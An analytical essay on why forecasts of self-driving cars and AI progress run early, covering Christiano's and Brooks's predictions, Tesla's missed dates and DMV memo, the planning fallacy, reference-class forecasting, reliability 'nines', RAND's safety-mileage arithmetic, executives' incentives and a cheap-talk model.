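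In the comments under the essay, he made a new forecast of when a member of the public could hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. His median (the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late) was two and a half years away, around January 2026.

It was very close. Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, 2026, which brought it to 10 cities. ConsumerAffairs lists the other six as Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Orlando isn't among the 50 largest cities by population, so a strict count would reach 10 only with Nashville, where rides began on April 7 according to Waymo's list of announcements. (Counting San Jose separately from San Francisco would move the date back to February.) The new services also began with invited riders, and Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities*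 (2026) noted that only a small number of people could ride at first. Waymo opened Dallas to everyone only after it had taken nearly 150,000 riders from a waiting list. If "a member of the public" means anyone who downloads the app, the tenth city came later in 2026.

One good result doesn't prove much about Christiano's skill. He changed his median from two years to two and a half within a minute of posting it, and told readers to take the change as a sign of how unstable the number was. Some of his bets had used a stricter standard, which required the service to be able to handle more than half of the commutes in each city. His forecast for that was three and a half years, or about January 2027, which looks doubtful. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reports that Waymo doesn't cover all of any city where it operates, let alone the wider metropolitan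 area.

Christiano's original bet compares well with the Tesla forecasts even though he lost it. Self-driving service reached ten cities between 31 and 33 months after his deadline, which he had set about seven years ahead. Musk's median delay was at least twice as long, even though his median lead time was less than one year. Christiano also stated a probability, so anyone listening to him in 2016 knew that he saw a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

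### Where the optimism was

Christiano is too kind to the companies. Dan Ammann, GM's president, and his colleagues gave investors a specific forecast, with a year, a type of service and a type of city. Senior executives at Baidu and Lyft also named dates, and Ford had its own. Whether or not these executives believed what they said, there were far too many of them to blame the optimism on Musk.

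Christiano is right about the headlines. Business Insider forecast in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, though it added that not all of them would be fully autonomous. The Guardian told readers to expect to be a "permanent backseat driver" by the same year. He also has a fair point about valuations. Rinehart cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion in autonomous vehicles by late 2022, but that much might have been reasonable for investors who saw even a modest chance of replacing most human drivers. Large investments show that people thought success was possible, but they are weak evidence of when people expected it.

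His claim that specialists were cautious is harder to check. It rests on only three conversations, which he was recalling seven years later, and engineers who thought the bet was a good one had less reason to argue with him. The bets are firmer evidence, because somebody was willing to risk money against him about a dozen times. But an even-odds bet shows only that the other person put the chance below 50 percent, and most of the people he argued with weren't building the cars.

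Public statements by specialists give his claim some support. In 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or technology industries was close to Level 5, Quartz reported. At the time, Toyota was among the companies promising self-driving cars by 2020, so a listener could have heard two quite different messages from the same firm.

Also in 2017, the consulting firm McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, that companies would at first confine them to particular areas, and that proving them safe might take years because the cars had to encounter so many uncommon situations. Gizmodo Australia rightly called this "remarkably prescient." McKinsey expected driverless cars fairly soon, followed by a slow rollout, which is close to what Urmson said two years later.

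Not every specialist was so careful. Henrik Christensen, a robotics professor at the University of California, San Diego, predicted in 2017 that driverless cars were 10 to 15 years away and that children born that year would never get to drive a car. Those children will start to reach licensing age in about 2033. Driverless taxis came sooner than he predicted, but only an extraordinary change in the next seven years would leave teenagers with no cars to drive.

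Specialists seem to have disagreed, with many much less optimistic than the companies' official forecasts. Good forecasts of self-driving cars were available in 2017, but they were less exciting than GM's and included no launch date.

### A sceptic's record

Rodney Brooks has the longest and most carefully kept record on the other side. He has worked on AI and robots since the 1970s, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded a company that sold thousands of industrial robots. On January 1, 2018, he published a set of dated predictions and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

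| Brooks's 2018 prediction, shortened | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Held, unless Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis over wider areas in 10 major cities | 2025 | Held; Waymo's tenth city opened in February 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Open; Waymo is in 15 markets |
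| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within their zone, in one major city | 2032 | Missed, on most readings |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

Brooks's prediction about 10 cities was very good. While executives were promising driverless cars for 2019, 2020 and 2021, he said that reaching 10 cities would take until at least 2025. (He also specified that people would drive the same cars themselves at other times, which hasn't happened.) In 2019, he correctly predicted that there would be no Tesla robotaxis on the road at the end of 2020.

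A reader who simply counts how many of Brooks's predictions have held will overrate him, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too soon. If it happens 50 years late or never, the prediction still holds, so somebody who picked absurdly distant dates would have a perfect record until the technology worked. Brooks acknowledges this and criticizes himself for being too optimistic when events run far behind his dates. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027, and he now calls that much too optimistic.

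Only Brooks's prediction for 2032 proved too pessimistic. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years early. He still declined to mark the prediction as a plain miss, because Waymo's cars rely on remote staff when the software can't resolve a situation, and they don't always stop where the passenger wants.

The complaint about stops is fair, because the prediction specified arbitrary pickup and drop-off points. Brooks rides with Waymo regularly and says it rarely leaves him at his house. The complaint about remote staff is weaker. In 2019 he wrote that an autonomous taxi must have no human safety driver, let the public choose the destination and charge for the ride, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo meets all three conditions. He also wrote that year that nobody may operate the car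 remotely, but a Waymo employee who sends guidance to a stuck car is not driving it.

Remote help does matter to the business. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks is right that such a service needs more people than its passengers see, but it is still the service he said would not exist before 2032. A sceptic can excuse a failed forecast by raising the standard afterwards, just as Musk's defenders can excuse a missed date by weakening what he meant.

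Brooks's newest judgments suggest that the habit has started to lead him into errors. On January 1, 2026, he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. By October, Texas had authorized hundreds of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, to run without a driver. The service is small and had a rough start, so he may still be right about its prospects, but he was wrong about the timing. For most of the decade, his sceptical forecasts were much more accurate than the executives' confident ones, but they became less reliable once the cars began to work.

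### What a Tesla engineer told the regulator

The best evidence on what people inside a company believed comes from Tesla. In January 2021, Musk said he was confident that his cars could reach full autonomy that year. On March 9, California DMV officials met Tesla employees and asked CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software, to address Musk's messaging about Level 5 "from an engineering perspective," according to meeting notes quoted by NBC Bay Area.

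Miguel Acosta, who headed the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, recorded Tesla's answer in a memo. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," he wrote, adding that Tesla was then at Level 2. Tesla had indicated that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement," and it couldn't say whether that rate would get the cars to Level 5 by the end of the year. The memo became public only because PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained it through a records request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

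The memo is limited evidence because it is an official's summary of what Moore said, and Jalopnik's *'Elon’s Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* could not confirm which tweet he meant. Moore also had a reason to sound modest to California officials, since the state's permit rules apply to autonomous cars and not to driver assistance. He did not say the forecast was impossible. But his account of the technology was accurate, and Tesla's customers still have a Level 2 system more than five years later.

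Musk and Moore worked for the same company and had access to much the same data. Musk extrapolated from how fast the software was improving, while Moore described what it could do at the time and wouldn't commit to more than that. An outsider who treated Tesla as a single forecaster would have missed this disagreement, just as one who treated Toyota that way in 2017 would have missed Pratt's view.

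The speaker's position in the company therefore matters a good deal when judging a date, but a technical background doesn't guarantee a sound forecast. Urmson was as expert as anyone in 2015, but he was leading the project and giving a public talk about it when he set a target his team had no way of meeting. The more useful statements came from people who were responsible for the technology and weren't announcing a launch, such as Moore in a meeting with his regulator or Pratt at his research institute. Such statements are also much harder to find. GM invited journalists to ride in its prototypes the week of its investor call, while Moore's assessment came out two months after his meeting, and only because someone outside the company asked for the file.

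## Separating honest error from salesmanship

When a company leader keeps missing announced dates, people start to suspect that the leader never believed them. Planners of railways and bridges have long faced the same suspicion. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) distinguishes two explanations for their bad forecasts: optimism bias, where planners sincerely believe figures that are too good, and strategic misrepresentation, where they know better but present the figures that will win approval. Both produce dates that are too early, so a list of missed deadlines can't show which explanation is right.

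Honest error could explain ten years of missed self-driving deadlines, although it is hard to believe that a sincere, well-informed developer would be wrong for that long. People misjudge their own projects even when they have nothing to sell, and driving software can look almost finished long before it is.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Forecasters who make this mistake are taking an inside view, adding up the time each step of the project should take. An outside view is based on how long similar projects took. A self-driving car developer taking the inside view would list the remaining engineering problems and allow a few months for each, while one taking the outside view would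 look at what happened to others who had a similar list.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses at the University of Waterloo. An interviewer phoned the students and asked them to forecast, as accurately as possible, when they would submit. The interviewer also asked for two other dates, one if everything went as well as it could and one if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

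| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

On average the students took 55.5 days, 64 percent longer than their best estimate, excluding four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The gap between the actual time and the worst-case forecast could have been due to chance, but students should not miss a worst-case date half the time.

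The forecasts were still informative. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. A forecaster can therefore misjudge dates badly and still correctly predict which of two projects will finish first.

In a second study, Buehler and his colleagues asked 104 students to predict when they would finish ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and told some of them that the researchers would check the forecasts against the results. The warning made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to sound diligent. On average, they were 74 percent sure that they would finish their academic tasks by the predicted time, but they finished only 37 percent of those tasks by then. This doesn't fully rule out vanity, since every student was giving a forecast to a researcher, but none of them had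 investors to please.

In a third study, students thought aloud while they made a forecast. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 1 percent were about problems they'd had before. When the researchers asked about earlier delays, students blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own delays than for their friends'. A developer who blames last year's missed date on a supplier, and the previous year's on a software rewrite, may sincerely be doing the same thing.

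Reminding people of their record doesn't remove the bias. In a fourth study, some students recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline. They were asked to keep this in mind while forecasting when they would finish a one-hour computer exercise, but were still too optimistic. The average bias disappeared only in a group that had to work out what date their own history implied and describe how events might lead to it. In that group, 60 percent finished on time, compared with 29 percent of students who had no reminder. Their individual forecasts were still no more accurate, since the forecasts were now too late about as often as they were too early.

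Outsiders are biased too. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish a task, the observers guessed too late. Brooks erred in the same direction when he forecast that no robotaxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they chose within its zone before 2032.

Having thousands of employees who could correct one another may not make a company less prone to the planning fallacy than a student is. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes two studies of hundreds of business students in which groups were even more optimistic than individuals. Large organizations have also badly missed their forecasts. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million.

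But the planning fallacy alone is too small to explain Tesla's record. If Musk's 2015 forecast of two years had been off by the same proportion as the students' best estimates, Tesla would have had complete autonomy by the spring of 2019.

### Correcting a forecast with a reference class

The Sydney Opera House is a famous example because its construction went so badly, so it is a poor guide to how late projects usually run. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, avoids this problem by collecting the results of many comparable projects. His method, reference class forecasting, is a systematic way to take the outside view.

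*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives the example of a city that wants to build a subway. The planners first assemble a reference class of similar projects completed in other cities. They then compare those projects' forecast costs with their actual costs and adjust their own forecast accordingly. Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI prepared figures of this kind on rail projects for the UK Department for Transport in 2004.

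According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the planners move their best guess toward the average result for the class and widen their range until it is as wide as the range of results in the class. They can skip this adjustment only if they have good reason to think they forecast much better than the people who planned the earlier projects. If they skip it without such a reason, they are likely to "grossly underestimate" the cost.

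The thesis students can serve as a small reference class. If a new student at the same stage expects to submit in 30 days, a better guess is about 49, because the earlier students took 1.64 times as long as they expected. The new student may well miss even a worst-case date, since about half of the earlier students missed theirs.

Experts often have the information they need to forecast more accurately but don't use it. Kahneman described a team that was planning a curriculum and forecast when it would finish. Its curriculum expert went along with the group's forecast. Someone then asked him how similar teams had done, and his answer led to a forecast that proved much more accurate.

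The hard part of the method is choosing a reference class. *Delusion and Deception* calls this "both art and science," and concedes that the outside view can fail when a result has no precedent. In 2015 a developer could have fairly argued that driverless cars had no precedent, because nobody had ever finished one. That argument got weaker each year. By January 2021, when Musk said that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year, the deadlines for at least five of his earlier forecasts had passed unmet, so he could have used his own record as the reference class instead of subways.

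### From a good demonstration to a reliable product

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, thinks the main trap is the gap between a demonstration and a product. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an early ride in a Waymo car, "in 2014 or something like that." The car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. Karpathy also mentions a much earlier demonstration, a Carnegie Mellon University truck that was driving itself on roads in 1986.

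Karpathy describes the work that follows a demonstration as a "march of nines." A system has one nine of reliability if it succeeds 90 percent of the time, two at 99 percent, and three at 99.9 percent. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and he says each takes about the same amount of work.

A hypothetical team has a car that completes 99 percent of its trips without a serious failure, and wants to reach 99.9999 percent, or one failure in a million trips. That is four more nines. If each nine takes two years, the team needs another eight years. The third column below uses 500,000 trips, about the number Waymo says it completes in a week.

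| Year | Trips that succeed | Failures in 500,000 trips | Chance that 20 demonstration rides all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 5,000 | 82% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 500 | 98% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 50 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 5 | 99.98% |
| 8 | 99.9999% | 0.5 | 99.998% |

A journalist who took 20 rides in year 0 would probably see no failures and could reasonably report that the car worked. The same journalist would notice almost no difference eight years later. But a company that launched a service of Waymo's present size in year 0 would have more than 700 serious failures a day.

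Two years per nine fits Karpathy's experience. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, four nines would take roughly seven to ten years.

Early progress makes the remaining work look even smaller. Suppose the same team had spent the previous two years getting from 90 to 99 percent, a gain of 4.5 percentage points a year. A manager who extends that trend in a straight line will expect to gain the last point in less than three months, and will be wrong by almost eight years without misreading any data. Tesla staff described Musk similarly to the California DMV in 2021, saying that he was extrapolating from the rate of improvement.

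Karpathy's rule is only a rule of thumb. He wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had achieved, and he offered no measurements. Later nines could take more time than earlier ones because the failures are harder to find, or less time if the company has more cars and better computers by then. He was also explaining the delay in hindsight. Still, the rule explains how a team can make real progress every year and remain years from a product, which the planning fallacy doesn't.

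The rule also applies only where failures are serious. An assistant that books the wrong restaurant one time in a hundred may still be worth having. Karpathy believes serious software work is more like driving in this respect, though others disagree.

### Why rare failures are hard to measure

A developer near the end of this process may be unable to tell how many nines of reliability the car has. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. It used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States.

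They started with the easiest case, in which the driverless cars have no fatal crashes at all during the test. If *F* is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the cars are no worse than people, a tester needs *n* to be large enough that cars exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

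(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 ÷ *F*

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety," a 2016 RAND report, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, less than half a percent of the total. So even Google could not have known from its test driving whether its cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

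Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring the rate takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

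Ten years later, Waymo has driven about as far as the 275-million-mile test requires: it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, which drove off. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but RAND's death rate for human drivers includes deaths that were somebody else's fault, so this one counts too. Allowing one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

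The comparison is rough because Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, while RAND's rate covers every kind of road. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on less serious crashes is already good. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent comparison by an insurance industry institute, using about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

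RAND calculated how much test driving a company would need to prove its cars are safe, but a company can launch without that proof. Waymo opened to the public long before it had 275 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock urged developers to find other ways of demonstrating safety. The calculation does explain why a developer who wrongly thinks its car is already safer than a person may keep that belief for years before crash data disproves it. Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026 are too few to tell us much about deaths, since about 0.02 deaths would be expected over that distance with human drivers.

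### How each solved problem uncovers another

A company also learns about more problems as its cars drive more miles. Google's test cars would have encountered a situation that comes up once in a million miles about once in their first six years. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it would have encountered the same situation about 50 times in three months, along with many others that the smaller fleet never saw.

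Some problems can't appear until a company has solved others. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways once its cars were good enough, then paused that service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how the cars handled freeway construction sites. Similarly, the San Francisco power cut could overwhelm Waymo's remote staff only because the company had a large driverless fleet.

The inside view is especially misleading for a new technology because an engineer's list of remaining work contains only the obstacles already found. The engineer may estimate every item correctly, finish them all on schedule, and then discover about as many new ones. Someone in that position could sincerely say every year that the car was a year away.

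### Signs of sincere error

Sincere error can therefore last for ten years, but that doesn't show that Musk's errors were sincere. A sign of sincerity is useful only if it is more common among sincere forecasters than among salesmen. Confidence doesn't help, because the students were confident and wrong with nothing to gain. Three other signs are more useful, although none is conclusive.

The first test is whether the speaker revises their forecasts after a miss. Christiano and Urmson both became more cautious over the years. Musk admitted his past errors in July 2023, which a pure salesman might have avoided, but he made another short-term forecast at the same time. His later forecasts kept the same short lead times, so he had acknowledged the error without changing how he made forecasts.

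Sincere people commonly fail to learn from past misses, as the students did when they recalled being late and then made another forecast that was too early. A developer's failure to revise its forecasts is therefore only weak evidence of salesmanship, though a real revision is good evidence of sincerity.

The second sign of an honest forecast is that it includes a range or a probability. A speaker who gives a range tells listeners how late the event could be, which makes the forecast less exciting but more useful. Musk's best-known forecasts named a single year. In January 2026 he was more careful and said "probably", but the range he gave was for how much of the country Tesla would cover, and the deadline was still a single date. A salesman can easily add "probably", and even an honest range is likely to be too narrow, as the students' worst-case dates were.

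The best of the three signs is whether a company tells regulators the same thing it tells the public. Someone who believes a date has little reason to sound less certain about it with officials. Tesla does badly on this test. Its Autopilot software director contradicted Musk in the 2021 DMV memo, and the company never applied for the permits that Musk's forecast for California depended on.

Even this evidence reveals more about Tesla than about what Musk believed. The engineer and Musk may have honestly disagreed, and the memo doesn't show whether the engineer had told Musk the same thing. Tesla's explanation that Musk was extrapolating supports the view that he was honest, since a sincere person could easily make that mistake. But employees would hardly have told a regulator that they thought their chief executive was making things up.

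A speaker's motive can also change over time. Musk could have believed the 2015 date completely and the 2021 date much less. He could also have believed both because he avoided asking the people who would have talked him out of them, which would be neither an honest mistake nor quite a lie. At most, the record shows that his early forecasts are easier to excuse than his later ones, because by 2021 he had many missed forecasts to learn from and engineers who would not commit to his date.

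Someone who only wants to know when self-driving cars will arrive doesn't have to decide whether a developer's forecast is an honest error or salesmanship. *Delusion and Deception* recommends using reference classes, the outcomes of similar past projects, to correct for both optimism and strategic misrepresentation, so a listener can adjust a predicted date the same way in either case. A customer who bought Full Self-Driving because of Tesla's predicted dates has more reason to care whether the company believed them.

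## Working out what the speaker gains from an early date

An outsider can rarely tell whether a company leader believes a date, but can often find out what the leader gains if other people believe it. A listener who knows the speaker's interests can judge whether the date is more likely to be too early or too late, though having something to gain doesn't make a forecast dishonest. Economists have worked out how much a listener can still learn from a speaker when both know about those interests.

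### What Tesla and Musk gain

Tesla started selling Full Self-Driving in October 2016, the same month Musk set his target of a hands-free drive across the country. No car could yet drive itself, so the value of the package depended on when buyers expected it to work. Someone who plans to keep a car for five years has no reason to pay for a feature that arrives in the sixth. The one-time US price reached $15,000 in 2022. *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, put active subscriptions at 1.28 million in the first quarter of 2026. Many of those customers presumably like the supervised version enough to pay for it anyway. Tesla collected money from the rest years before it had anything unsupervised to give them.

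The share price matters more. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), which advises boards on pay, put Tesla's market value at about $1 trillion in November 2025 and its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) at $13 billion. Investors were therefore paying about 77 times EBITDA, mostly for businesses that barely existed. Robots account for part of that, but Musk had said in 2022 that Tesla would be worth next to nothing without self-driving.

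A date affects such a price even if nobody changes their mind about how big the business will eventually be. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return will pay $83 today for $100 of profit that arrives in two years, but only $39 if it arrives in ten. Persuading that investor to expect the profit in two years instead of ten therefore more than doubles what they will pay today.

Tesla has also raised money soon after a bold forecast. In May 2019, ten days after Musk forecast a million robotaxis, the company announced a sale of shares and convertible notes that brought in more than $2 billion. The timing shows that Tesla stood to gain from the forecast that spring, but not that this was why Musk made it.

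Musk's 2025 pay award offers him 423.7 million Tesla shares, about 12 percent of the company, in 12 portions. Verdict reported that Tesla's filing valued the award at $87.8 billion and that it could be worth around $1 trillion if he met every goal. Shareholders approved it in November 2025 with about 75 percent support, according to Stocktwits. According to R&D World, to earn each portion Musk must raise Tesla's market value by a further step and also meet one of a set of operating goals.

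| Goal | Level for the full award | Could a forecast alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $8.5 trillion | Yes, if investors go on believing it for six months |
| Paid Full Self-Driving subscriptions | 10 million | Partly, because people may subscribe in expectation of unsupervised driving |
| Vehicles delivered since Tesla began | 20 million | A little, if buyers expect their cars to become driverless |
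| Robotaxis in commercial operation | 1 million | No |
| Humanoid robots | 1 million | No |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $400 billion | Hardly, except through subscriptions and car sales |

A forecast alone can't earn Musk any of these shares, because he must also meet an operating goal for each portion. A brief jump in the share price wouldn't be enough either, since Tesla tests market value on both a 30-day and a six-month average. The shares he earns take seven and a half to ten years to vest. An early date does more for the large stake he already owned, which gains value whenever the share price rises, whether or not Tesla meets a robotaxi goal.

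The robotaxi goal can also be compared with Musk's public forecasts. In 2019 he forecast more than a million robotaxis on the road within 20 months, whereas the 2025 award gives him ten years to reach one million. Tesla's chair called the award's operating goals "very ambitious" in an interview that the company filed with regulators. The ten years is a limit, not a forecast, so the board may have expected him to get there sooner. Still, the directors evidently thought that a million robotaxis within a decade deserved an extraordinary reward.

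Long vesting periods might make executives more careful. *Managers' Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* found that lengthening them can make managers more forthcoming with bad news. But long vesting had no obvious effect on Musk, who forecast two months after the vote that driverless cars would be in a quarter to half of the country by the end of 2026.

### What AI companies gain

Anthropic provides the best figures because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the sale and accompanying private placements raised more than $107 billion, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares at $83 each, for a total of about $1.9 billion.

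Anthropic's valuation depends less on forecasts than Tesla's does, because its sales have grown almost as fast as its price. In the summer of 2025 it was worth $61 billion and had annualized revenue of nearly $4.5 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. By the third quarter of 2026 its quarterly revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The valuation had risen about 25-fold, and annualized revenue about 15-fold. Investors who bought at the offering paid roughly 22 times annualized revenue, compared with 14 times the year before. They expected a lot of growth, but most of the increase in price reflected revenue Anthropic was already earning.

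Expectations about the future of AI still matter to those investors. Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the US, as saying that Anthropic's main plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. An investor who thought recursive self-improvement was 20 years away would have reason to pay less for the shares.

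The other companies have also raised money or prepared to. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion in June 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering the same month. Altman has since signaled that it won't go ahead for now because of safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Early dates probably help with hiring, though it is hard to say how much. A researcher who could work anywhere may prefer the company that seems closest to AGI, and one who is paid partly in shares will care what those shares might be worth. Someone who hears that AI will soon do the research may decide to join now rather than get another degree first.

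An early date can also help a developer keep its customers. In 2025 nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, the Los Angeles Times reports. Such customers can leave whenever a rival's model looks better, so Anthropic gains a lot if they expect its next models to improve quickly. But an early AGI date can also hurt sales, because a firm that expects far better systems within two years may put off an expensive project until they arrive.

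Commercial and public motives are hardest to separate in policy. Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on AI regulation in 2025 and argued for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Both positions are more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. Chip limits would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei over the chip limits, but his view is no more disinterested than Amodei's, because Nvidia sells the chips.

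Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the risks to help his business. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that his concerns are genuine and that "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can." He told Big Technology that he had become more outspoken as the systems became more powerful. A sincere person would do that, but so would a salesman whose company was growing. The sincere explanation fits with his having left OpenAI over safety.

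A sincere warning can still contain a biased date. If governments prepare for powerful AI three years too soon, they waste some money, but if they prepare three years too late, the result could be a disaster. Someone who cares only about avoiding the disaster may therefore stress the earliest dates they think possible. So even if Amodei is honest about the danger, his date may not be his best guess.

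AI companies also have reasons to make the technology sound further off or less dangerous. An alarmed public may demand strict regulation, and investors may not want to own a company that describes its product as a threat to everyone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down the danger a good deal to make the company sound normal. Yet CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings in the same document that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Both accounts can be true. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, which gives them some legal protection, and a filing can include a warning without giving it much emphasis.

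Nearly all of Tesla's commercial interests favor an early date. Most of an AI company's do too, but its leader may prefer a later date when speaking to a legislature that is considering strict rules, so the audience for a forecast matters.

### How much an interested speaker can tell a listener

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk from a speaker with a stake in the listener's response can still convey information, but only roughly, and that it conveys less as their interests diverge. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version for economics students at MIT that applies easily to a company leader describing a project.

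Let *t* be how close the project is to completion, from 0 (far off) to 1 (nearly done). The leader knows *t*, but the listener knows only that every value is equally likely, and so would guess 0.5 without any message. After hearing a message, the listener forms a belief *a* about *t*.

The listener wants to be right and loses (*a* − *t*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The leader wants the listener's belief to exceed the truth by *b*, and so loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Both know what *b* is. Suppose it is 0.1, so a leader whose project is really at 0.5 would like the listener to believe 0.6.

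Exact statements can't work, because the leader and the listener would never settle on what the numbers mean. If the listener took every number literally, the leader at 0.5 would say 0.6. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the leader would respond by adding 0.2, and so on.

Vaguer messages can work, because exaggerating with a vague message risks going too far. Suppose the leader can say only "far" or "near," and says "far" whenever *t* is below some cut-off *c*. A listener who hears "far" should believe the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. One who hears "near" should believe the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. For both to keep to this arrangement, a leader exactly at the cut-off must be equally happy with either belief, so the belief that leader would like, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

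*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

*c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. A listener who hears "far" believes 0.15, and one who hears "near" believes 0.65. A leader whose project is at 0.25 would like the listener to believe 0.35, but can only produce a belief of 0.15 or 0.65. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.35, the leader truthfully says "far."

Adding a third message, such as "halfway," would break the arrangement. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so that a leader who exaggerates would push the listener's estimate higher than the leader wants. Three such ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083, and two fit if it is below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, the cut-off for "far" reaches zero, so every leader says "near" and the listener learns nothing.

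| Leader's bias, *b* | Messages that can work | Cut-offs | Belief after the most optimistic message | Reduction in the listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.50 | 0% |

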